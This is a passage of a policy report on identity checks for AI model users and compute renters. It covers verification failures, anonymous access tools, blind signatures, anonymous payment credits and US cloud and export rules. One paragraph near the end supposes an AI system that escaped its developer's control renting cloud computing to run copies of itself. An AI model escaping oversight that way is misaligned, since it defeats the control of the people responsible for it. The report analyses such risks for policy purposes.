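The same applicant can also get different results from different companies. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic's program accepted them instantly, while OpenAI rejected their application for personal research even though Persona had verified their ID. The companies may have different rules, but the researcher suspected a bug. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in this verification process, so some rejections may have had nothing to do with the applicants.

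### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI staff told Chenchaohsun that they couldn't reset the check or allow another attempt, although OpenAI now lets some applicants retry or appeal. One mistake can affect a whole company. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a user reports that the system rejected their company because the face in the check didn't match the ID, and that none of the company's other account owners could then start a new check.

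Keeping secret which test someone failed hinders forgers, who could otherwise fix that part of the forgery. But it also leads honest people to behave like fraudsters. Chenchaohsun planned to open a new account, as banned users do. The South Korean user's repeated attempts could have looked like an automated attack, since Smile ID treats many failures in a short time as a sign of one.

A provider could give partial reasons for a rejection without helping forgers much. It could tell applicants whether the photo was unreadable, the name didn't match, or they were ineligible for some other reason. Honest applicants could then take a better photo or correct the name. EU law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, though it is unclear whether losing access to an AI model counts as a serious effect.

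### Where people go instead

Some rejected users switch to a competitor. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a post by a Californian who reported that their projects had come to a standstill and that they were moving to other providers. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a user who had worked without trouble for almost two months canceled their subscription after OpenAI flagged their work and wouldn't verify them. These posts show what happened to a few people, but not how much income or research has been lost overall because of the checks.

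A rejected user may lose little by switching to a Chinese open-weight model for ordinary programming. A security team loses more, because open models lag further behind in cybersecurity. A researcher who studies how a particular closed model behaves can't substitute another model.

Others turn to resellers, which can read their requests and may not supply the model they paid for. This can also weaken the provider's own security, because excluding a larger number of honest people gives the distillation networks more ordinary traffic to hide among.

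### Why providers refuse

Providers refuse some customers because violating sanctions law can cost a provider far more than one customer pays. Other refusals are meant to prevent abuse. Biometric Update notes that OpenAI introduced its organization check after announcing that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it suspected of surveillance and influence operations.

Providers may also be unable to verify a genuine applicant. If a government offers no electronic access to its ID records, the provider has to judge the document by its appearance, which becomes riskier as forgeries improve. It could hire people who know the country's documents, but that may not pay when only a few hundred customers live there. Refusing these applicants is cheaper for the provider, and most of the resulting harm falls on the applicants.

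### Remedies

Banks have faced a similar problem for longer. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial regulators, criticizes customer checks that accept only a few documents as proof of identity, such as a passport and proof of address, which poor people often lack (AFI 2019). It notes that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recognizes that these need not worsen exclusion. Women's World Banking recommends simpler electronic checks and alternative ways to verify people. An AI company could similarly accept weaker evidence from some applicants and, at first, set lower usage limits for them or monitor them more closely.

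Accepting more documents would help people like Chenchaohsun, who had a passport ready. Allowing one retry with a different document would take little effort, but it would also give a forger a second chance.

Human review would help people whose documents the software misreads. In the earlier hypothetical, a check on a million applicants rejects 19,980 honest people and 900 malicious ones. If all of them appealed, each review cost $5, and reviewers made the right decision 90% of the time, the reviews would cost about $104,000 and admit 17,982 more honest people, or one for every $5.80. They would also admit 90 more malicious people, nearly doubling the 100 who had already passed. That increase might be acceptable for an image model but not for a model that can write exploits.

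Local partners could improve the original decision. According to Mastercard, which works with Smile ID, businesses in 25 African countries use Smile ID's tools to verify customers. Where a partner has access to government records, it can confirm that a faded card is genuine. But another company would then handle the person's ID and facial data.

An institution could vouch for researchers who apply, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biology. This would help a doctoral student whose university the provider trusts, but not someone who works alone. A bug bounty platform could vouch for independent security researchers like Alenezi, because it knows which flaws they have found and whether they followed the rules.

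Digital credentials could help migrants and refugees. In *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026), a World Bank specialist explains that people keep these credentials when they cross a border, so they don't have to start again in each country. She warns that requiring an expensive smartphone would exclude the poorest people, and suggests alternatives such as QR codes on paper. Over 2.8 billion people still lack access to a digital ID they can use online, so AI companies would also have to keep accepting physical documents.

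These remedies don't help people in countries that a provider doesn't serve. Anthropic could reach about 500 million more people by supporting the 13 countries that are on OpenAI's list but not its own. In Cuba and Iran, US sanctions limit what any American provider can offer, even to people who can prove who they are.

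## Who needs anonymous access, and can a check preserve it?

Some people could easily pass an identity check but would put themselves or others at risk by taking one. Kaye (2015), then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that journalists, lawyers and researchers rely on anonymity and encryption to protect themselves and the people who confide in them. He added that for many people, searching and communicating securely may be the only way to explore their religion, gender or sexuality. A conversation with an AI model can reveal more than a search, because users paste in whole documents and explain why they are asking.

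### What users would reveal

The five cases in the table are invented.

| User | What the provider could learn | Who might demand or use it |
|---|---|---|
| A dissident translating reports of police torture | The dissident's name, the reports, and perhaps the witnesses | Their government, through a legal request or hacking |
| A journalist summarizing a leaked memo | The journalist's name and the memo, before publication | Prosecutors looking for the leaker, or the company that lost the memo |
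| An engineer asking whether an employer's waste dumping is illegal | The employer, the facts, and the engineer's doubts | The employer, in a lawsuit |
| A woman asking about abortion pills where abortion is a crime | Her name, her condition and her plans | Police or prosecutors |
| A researcher testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests | A long list of alarming prompts from one person | The provider itself, which could ban the researcher |

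*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of sensitive ChatGPT conversations that, in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that." An identity check attaches a reliable name to those conversations, which exist with or without the check.

Many countries let journalists keep their sources secret, although Kaye found that governments often breach this protection. A law that protects a reporter's own notes may not cover a copy on an AI company's servers. For the engineer, the question itself may reveal who asked it if only three people know about the dumping.

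*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes women who gave chatbots sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health. Participants worried about surveillance and prosecution. These worries have some basis, because HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, doesn't currently protect health data in general-purpose chatbots.

### Researchers who test models

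A researcher who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests has to send it some. The provider may mistake this for an attack, and a ban tied to the researcher's identity could end the research. A solo developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum thread about OpenAI's 2025 ID check, similarly feared that an unexplained ban would leave customers stranded. The developer planned to arrange alternatives to OpenAI, but someone who studies OpenAI's models can't substitute another company's.

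A provider could offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow published rules and report what they find. This would protect researchers who give their names. But a provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat those accounts differently, for example by giving them stricter filters. An independent organization could avoid this problem by vetting researchers and giving them accounts that the provider can't trace to individuals.

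### Do people stop asking?

Kaye argued that fear of disclosure probably deters people from looking things up, but he gave no figures. Surveys at least show that people care about disclosure. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. A good reason for using the data, such as fighting terrorism, did not significantly change their concern. An offer worth $200 did not persuade them to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their data.

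Worry doesn't always change what people do. The women in the reproductive health study shared intimate details anyway, and participants often didn't know or misunderstood what happened to their data. An ID check might make the risk more obvious and lead some of them to stop asking, but neither study tested this.

### Abuse and existing traces

Anonymity also protects terrorists, criminals and bullies, as Kaye acknowledged. He argued that police have other tools, such as wiretaps and location tracking, and that governments had not generally shown why restrictions were necessary. This argument is weaker for AI models that can write exploits, because the provider might supply the exploit itself, whereas a phone company only carries a criminal's messages.

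Another objection is that most users aren't anonymous. A provider can see a subscriber's payment details and IP address, and Kaye himself called the privacy of a pseudonym "superficial" unless the user also hides these traces. An ID check therefore removes little anonymity from someone who subscribes at home with their own credit card, but much more from a dissident who uses a free account through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their IP address. Even the subscriber loses some protection, because without the check an investigator might have to ask a bank or an internet company for their name, and it could refuse.

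Kaye recommended that governments not make identification a condition of using online services, and that companies reconsider their own policies. He would allow restrictions only case by case, when they are necessary and proportionate. The more harmless people a measure affects, the stronger the justification it needs. By that standard, an ID check would be hard to defend for everyone who wants a translation, and easier to defend for people who want working exploits. Privacy International's *Encryption and Anonymity create "a zone of privacy online"* welcomed the report, and the group published a supporting booklet with ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, and a Harvard legal clinic. However, the report is advice, and the human rights treaties behind it mainly bind governments. Court rulings that protect anonymous speech against the state may not apply to a company's terms of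 service.

### Services that hide the user

A privacy proxy passes a user's prompts to a model without identifying the user. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai is one of the simplest to use, and its free version doesn't require an account. DuckDuckGo removes IP addresses and other identifying metadata, so requests to Anthropic and OpenAI appear to come from DuckDuckGo. The model providers agree to delete prompts as soon as they have answered them, and not to train on them.

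The best models on Duck.ai require a subscription, and the most expensive plan adds Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable (DuckDuckGo's help page). Fable may be missing because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which conflicts with a promise of immediate deletion. A proxy also can't remove what users type about themselves. According to DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, a name in a prompt still reaches the model provider, although the provider can't tell whether that person typed it.

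Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)* is an interview with Ken Liu and Erik Chi, two doctoral students who founded the Open Anonymity Project. They say that ChatGPT's incognito mode hides a conversation from the user's history but leaves it tied to the account. The project's chat service, *oa-chat*, aims to prevent the model provider from linking conversations to a person or to each other. It gives each session a new temporary key, so a provider that receives 100 requests can't tell whether they came from one person or 100.

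*ProxyGPT* (2024) describes another design, in which volunteers submit other people's questions to popular chatbots from their own browsers. If a provider requires ID, a stranger's prompts are on record under the volunteer's name, and the volunteer may lose their account because of those prompts.

Other services hide the prompts instead of the user. They run the model in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that its operator isn't supposed to be able to read. In principle, a court can't make the operator hand over prompts it can't see. But *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cautions that users can't yet fully verify any such service. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, its enclaves don't save prompts, but the company keeps account and billing records and its login contractor keeps IP logs, so Tinfoil still knows who its users are. Duck.ai hides its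 users' identities from Anthropic, but Anthropic still sees their prompts. OpenPCC, an open standard presented by the Cloud Security Alliance, aims to hide both identities and prompts, along with clues from payment and timing.

A closed model can run in an enclave only if the company that owns it agrees.

### Recognizing people by their prompts

Liu distinguishes two kinds of sensitive prompts. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so that question is sensitive only if someone knows who asked it. But if a user shares a résumé and then talks to the model for an hour as if in therapy, the conversation itself identifies them, even if the anonymizing proxy works perfectly.

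Less obvious clues can also identify people. Pham and colleagues tested this on two collections of real conversations, one with coding agents and one with general chatbots. They sorted the conversations by date and treated the oldest three-quarters as a provider's records of named users and the rest as anonymous. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar one on record.

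The method correctly identified about 50–75% of the known coding users from at least one conversation, and up to 10% of the chatbot users. Both figures assume that the provider accepts a false match for 10% of the people it has no records of. The coding result comes from only about 30 known users. Tools that removed names or rewrote prompts in a uniform style made little difference, partly because one recognizable conversation is enough to expose someone. Text alone can also be enough for a model to identify its author. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026) cites the writer Kelsey Piper's report that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from short passages.

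Suppose 1,000 people chat through a proxy, and the provider has old records of 500 of them. At the rates for chatbot users, the provider would correctly identify at most 50 of those 500 and match about 50 of the other 500 to the wrong person. These matches would be poor evidence in court, but a secret police force might still act on them.

### Signing a message without seeing it

A proxy hides the user but doesn't show the model provider whether they are eligible. Cryptography can hide the user and prove that they are eligible. Someone could show an ID to an organization the provider trusts, receive a token, and use it later without anyone being able to connect that use to the ID check.

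The basic tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (Bhardwaj, 2025) compares it to signing a sealed envelope so that the signature is also valid for the letter inside. The signer never reads the letter, but anyone can later confirm the signature.

In this example with tiny numbers, all results are remainders after division by 33, which is public. The issuer, which checks IDs and signs tokens, has a public exponent of 3 and a private exponent of 7. Raising a number to the 3rd power and then to the 7th returns the original number.

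1. The user's device picks a message, 5, which acts as the token's serial number, and a secret blinding factor, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the issuer the 7.
2. The issuer checks the user's ID and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, it returns 28.
3. The device removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2, which gives 14. This is the signature on the original message.
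4. Later, the user sends the AI provider the message 5 and the signature 14. The provider computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The division works because signing undoes the cube. The issuer received 2³, and its signature turned this back into a plain 2.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, the 7 doesn't reveal the message, because it could equally have come from the message 13 and the blinding factor 4, since 13 × 4³ = 832, which also leaves 7. The provider keeps a list of used serial numbers so that nobody can use a token twice. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent.

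As *two faces of blindness* explains, a dishonest issuer could still sign each envelope slightly differently, remember how, and recognize the signatures later. With the method above, it would need a different key for each user, so users should check that everyone gets the same public key. They should also wait before using a token. If the issuer signs only one token in a morning and someone spends one a minute later, the timing will reveal the connection, whatever cryptography is used.

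### One account per hidden person

A blind-signed token usually works once, while an anonymous credential can be reusable and can prove, for example, that its holder lives in a supported country. The credential relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* lists real uses of these techniques, including single-use tokens in Google's VPN and reusable credentials in the messaging app Signal. OONI, whose volunteers measure internet censorship, needed to keep out fake volunteers without learning the names of real ones. No existing system met all its requirements, so OONI built its own.

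A simpler approach is to give each person a batch of ordinary signed credentials to use once each, so that different websites can't link the person's visits. But *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out that the issuer has seen every credential, so it can identify the holder if a website shares the one it received.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes using anonymous credentials to prove that someone is a real person. An issuer, such as a state that already assigns tax numbers, would give each person at most one credential. The holder would use a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer could link the pseudonyms. China's national network number also hides a person's name from websites, but the state can still look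 up the name.

An AI company could allow one account per pseudonym, cap its usage, and block it after abuse without knowing the user's name. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single organization can decide who counts as a person online. But each person could then get a credential from each issuer. With five issuers, someone who needed 24,000 accounts, about as many as were used in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, would have to recruit at least 4,800 people.

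### Paying without a name

Anonymous access to an API also needs anonymous payment, since a credit card would identify the user. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin propose a system in which a user deposits money once, for example $100, and then makes hundreds of requests that the provider can't link to the user or to each other.

Each request uses a numbered ticket and includes a zero-knowledge proof that the user's deposit covers the request. Because the provider doesn't know the cost in advance, it charges the maximum price and refunds the difference. With a $10 deposit and a $1 maximum, a user can make ten requests. If each one costs 20 cents, the refunds total $8 and pay for eight more.

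To stop people from using a ticket twice, each request also reveals one point on a secret line, *y* = *k* + *a* × *x*. Here *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is a slope that changes with each ticket, and *x* is a number computed from the prompt. Suppose *k* is 12 and *a* is 3. A prompt with *x* = 2 gives the point (2, 18). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so a user who spends each ticket only once doesn't reveal the key. If the user spends the same ticket on another prompt with *x* = 5, the provider also gets (5, 27). It can then calculate the slope, (27 − 18) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the key, 18 − 3 × 2 = 12, which lets it take the user's deposit.

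Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if the user breaks its rules, for instance by asking how to build a weapon. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The public can also see how often the provider destroys deposits. A researcher who tests a model's refusals would clearly risk losing this deposit, and might have to give up their anonymity to appeal.

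Commenters on the proposal *ZK API Usage Credits* found several weaknesses. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the length and timing of answers can link a user's requests to one another. He suggested selling answers in a few standard sizes, which he estimated would cost users 20–40% more. Another commenter noted that the deposit is a public transaction, which investigators could trace through a cryptocurrency exchange's identity records. A third argued that people who really want privacy will run their own model, but someone else estimated that the hardware for a top model would cost around $50,000.

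One reader also wrote that know-your-customer rules would prevent OpenAI from adopting the system. That seems too strong for the US, where API providers' ID checks are voluntary, but OpenAI would still need a way to keep out people on sanctions lists.

Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a simpler version that uses blind-signed tokens. It builds on Privacy Pass, which lets people who solve one of Cloudflare's "are you human?" puzzles skip later ones without being tracked. There is demand for such credits, but adoption is slow. In November 2025, a user asked the AI service Venice.ai to accept blind-signed credits, and *rsa blind signature authorisations* lists the request as part of the backlog.

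### What the provider gives up

The more thoroughly a system hides its users, the less a provider can do about abuse.

| Type of access | What the provider can link | Can it keep a banned person out? | Can it notice a harmful project split into many requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified account | All requests, to a name | Usually, unless they use someone else's identity | Yes |
| Personhood credential | All requests, to a pseudonym | Until they get a credential from another issuer | Yes |
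| Privacy proxy | All requests, to the proxy | Only with the proxy's help | Probably not |
| Unlinkable tokens | Nothing beyond one request or session | No, unless the issuer stops giving them tokens | No |

With unlinkable tokens, someone could split a question about a virus into fifty harmless-looking ones, and the provider could not tell that they came from the same person. A pseudonym allows the provider to link the questions, but it also links the person's other conversations, and their combined content may reveal who the person is.

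Even with pseudonyms, bans are weaker than they would be with real names. A person has a different pseudonym at each company, so Anthropic couldn't warn OpenAI about someone it had just blocked. It also couldn't give the police a name after a serious attack. Some cryptographic systems let an authority uncover a user's identity in such cases. That might satisfy investigators, but the dissident would have to trust the authority and every government with power over it.

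People can also give their credentials to someone else. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms," where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. People lend and sell named accounts too, but lending an anonymous one is less risky because nobody can trace the abuse back to the lender. An issuer can make lending less convenient by having credentials expire quickly, but then everyone has to be checked more often.

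For these reasons, anonymous credentials suit moderately risky uses better than the most dangerous ones. They could replace the ID check for an image model or a higher usage limit, but not the vetting for exploit writing, which depends on knowing the applicant's employer and watching what they do.

### Someone still has to check

Anonymous credentials move the identity check to the issuer, which still has to look at a passport or some other proof. People without ID are still shut out, and the issuer can still leak the documents it checks.

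Persona, the vendor behind Anthropic's checks, already offers a limited way to separate identity records from records of use. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a system for age checks in which a business obtains a blind-signed token from Persona, then redeems it for a customer's result over a connection that hides the source of the request. Persona sees the customer's ID but can't tell which business wanted the check, and the business might learn only that the customer is over 18. Persona has published its designs so that others can look for flaws. If Anthropic used something similar for its identity checks, a thief who broke into Persona would not learn who uses Claude. Anthropic would still have the user's conversations and payment details.

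Other proposals try to avoid relying on a special issuer. *πCreds* (2026) describes software that runs inside a secure enclave and logs in to a person's existing accounts, such as a bank or hospital portal. A language model reads the records there and issues a credential that contains only its conclusion. A biologist might prove their expertise this way without giving a name, but the paper warns that someone could make purchases just to look like an expert.

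Ring signatures let one member of a group sign a message without revealing which member signed. An engineer could use one to prove that a warning came from inside their company. But as *today's ring signatures and related tools* points out, this works only if someone has already established that the members' cryptographic keys belong to real people.

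## Is it better to check customers at the model or at the data center?

OpenAI and Anthropic check people who want to use a finished model, but compute providers could also check the people who rent their chips. This would reach people who never deal with a model's developer, and providers would need to do few checks if they checked only their largest customers. Most US rules and bills about customer checks cover compute providers rather than model providers.

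### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers, mainly cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to run KYC checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The threshold, measured in total operations performed by the customer's chips, would start at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The government would review it regularly, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing.

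A company above the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. The provider would also collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of the company's key staff and beneficial owners, and check them against official registries. It would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer who had said it would only run a model.

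The provider would keep records on all these customers but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.

Egan and Heim thought this was workable because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total use without looking at its code or data. A customer who wants thousands of chips at once usually has to negotiate with sales staff, which gives the provider time for a check. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. For the few in between, they suggested warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off anyone who reached it without passing the check.

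They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers to other suppliers. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and stop providing it, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

Banking history suggests that such a rule would need enforcement. US banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and the number of reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore recommended substantial fines and rewards for whistleblowers.

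### A few huge customers or millions of small ones

The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model is a training run of 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, that run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. It would last 289 days on 10,000 chips and cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The whole project could use two to four times as much computing because developers also run experiments.

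Few customers rent that much. A provider could spend $10,000 investigating one of them and add less than 0.01% to the cost of the run. A harmful request to a finished model might cost 2 cents. A $2 identity check costs 100 times as much as that request, but the provider needs to do it only once per user.

### Orders and drafts that never took full effect

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from launching attacks from rented American servers, so it covered even a customer with one small server. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

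In January 2024, the department published a draft rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies to ask all customers whether they were foreign, then collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own 2021 order stayed in effect, but the department appears never to have finished the rule, since members of Congress were still proposing a similar duty in June 2026.

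California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include these requirements.

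The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to use export controls. Its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies that they might be assisting an illegal export if they helped train such a model for a company based outside a list of approved countries.

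SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would require cloud companies to track what customers with more than 10,000 chips were doing. It argued that this would effectively outlaw confidential computing, in which the provider can't see the customer's data. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

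Another BIS rule, from January 2026, let companies apply to sell certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese data center could therefore have to check its customers under an American license, while American cloud companies had no general duty to check theirs. The condition has little effect at present because Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200 chips to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

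### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting didn't count as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says its new rule brings the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping chips.

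A supplier now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of those places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

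That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units, and about 760 of these chips reach the limit. They would need more than ten years to complete the training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller clusters than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only for customers from certain countries.

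The rule makes chip suppliers apply for the license, but data centers also have to check their customers. Data centers must carry out "robust due diligence," including on indirect owners, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. As with Anthropic's ownership rule, the test depends on where the parent company is based. SemiAnalysis wrote that a similar test in the earlier Diffusion Rule would have counted Volvo as Chinese, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

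How a customer uses the chips matters in one case. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. To rely on it, a data center would need a way to know that the customer was running such a system and not training a frontier model.

Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, and the public can comment until January 19. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese developer might also try to stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators.

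### What Congress might add

The November rule applies to exporting chips or transferring them within a foreign country, so it may not cover chips that never leave the United States. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to deal with Chinese companies that rent computing power from American cloud providers.

Reports differ on what the bill would do. It would impose know-your-customer rules on US cloud companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). But *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, which they can't do now because of the law on customer records. The bill could do both. Letting companies report misuse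 would achieve less than requiring them to check their customers, because a company can't report a customer it hasn't identified.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). With such a law, the government would no longer have to rely on its power over the physical chips. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill.

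Similar language may reach the president through the annual defense bill. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were attaching three export-control bills to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, Faisal reports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress had not yet passed the package, and the Cloud Security Act was not one of the three.

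### The two checks compared

The data center column describes a check that applies only to very large customers, as in Egan and Heim's proposal.

| | Check at the model | Check at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | Up to hundreds of millions, many of them individuals | Probably dozens, nearly all of them organizations |
| What the checker can see | Prompts and answers, unless a contract or a secure enclave prevents it | Chip-hours, the type and layout of the chips, and payments |
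| Harms it addresses | Fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons, distillation | Secret training of dangerous models, evasion of chip export controls |
| Ways around it | Stolen or borrowed accounts, resellers, downloaded models | Splitting a project between providers, shell companies, buying or smuggling chips |
| Privacy cost | Links people's names to their private conversations | Collects owners' personal details, and may lead to closer inspection of customers' work |
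| Effect of foreign providers | Users can switch to a foreign model, over which the US has little control | Customers can rent abroad, but the US can restrict the supply of American chips |

Checking customers at the data center is cheaper and affects far fewer people, but it can't detect most everyday abuse. When a criminal asks Claude for malware, the company that hosts Claude sees only that its customer, Anthropic, is using some chips, and those same chips may be helping a student with homework a second later.

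A check at the model can't detect people who train their own model or run a downloaded one. GLM-5.3's 320 gigabytes of parameters would fit on a standard server with eight H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the server costs $384 a day. The server has about 1% of the processing power set as the limit in the November rule, and an even smaller share of the power needed to train a frontier model. An attacker who rented one to run a downloaded model would therefore avoid the check at the data center as well.

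Only a check on ordinary cloud customers, like the one Trump ordered in 2021, would reach that attacker. Egan and Heim suggested combining it with their scheme, so that everyone who rents computing power would face a light check and only the largest customers a thorough one. This would have some of the same problems as checking model users, since a cloud company would have to verify a huge number of honest people who only want to host a website.

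### What a cloud company can tell about its customers

Even a large customer can hide what it is doing. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take many chips, and confidential computing can prevent the provider from seeing the customer's work. Egan and Heim thought that how a customer wants its chips connected could help tell the two apart, because training needs especially fast links. But this is only a clue, and a customer could still misreport what kind of model it was training.

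Customers might also split a large project between several providers to stay under the threshold. This would slow training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but an individual provider might never notice. Providers could compare customer lists with a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which reveals the customers they have in common and keeps the rest secret. They might first need assurance from the government that doing so wouldn't violate antitrust law.

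Companies that buy their own chips aren't cloud customers. Egan and Heim suggested that big technology companies might have to keep similar records about their own training, which would probably need a new executive order. The government would already know who these companies were and would mainly want to find out what they were building. It can also be hard to tell from a chip sale who will use the chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny from US policymakers, and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China.

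Checking cloud customers could make it harder for an AI system that escaped its developer's control to rent computing power and run copies of itself. If cloud companies confirmed that each customer was a real person or a registered organization, the system would need someone's help or a stolen identity. A check at the model would do little to stop it, because the system would already have its own copy of the weights.

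### Companies that rent chips and sell models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips and also sell access to models, so one company could run both checks. It would need to verify each customer only once, and it could notice patterns that a separate model developer or compute provider would miss. For example, if an account collected millions of answers from Claude and then rented 1,000 chips, the customer might be distilling the model. But a university lab that tests models and trains its own could look much the same, so the pattern would justify asking the customer about it, but not banning them.

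The three cloud companies may be reluctant to check customers closely, because a customer who rents 1,000 chips is valuable and difficult questions might send them to a competitor. All three also develop their own AI models, so customers may not want to tell them much about the models they are training themselves. A law that required the checks could forbid cloud companies from using the answers for anything else.

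When two companies are involved in providing a model, it can also happen that neither monitors for misuse. On Amazon's newer Bedrock route, for example, Anthropic can't watch for misuse as it can in its own app, so nobody would be watching if Amazon didn't.

Smaller hosting companies often run open-weight models and charge by the request, and many of them probably rent their chips. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers ask about anyone a customer sublets computing power to. A provider could go further and require the host to check its own users as a condition of the rental. That might reach resellers like the one that apparently supplied DeepSeek's model to the attacker in South Korea. A model developer cannot impose such a condition on a company that downloaded the weights under an open license.

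### Using both

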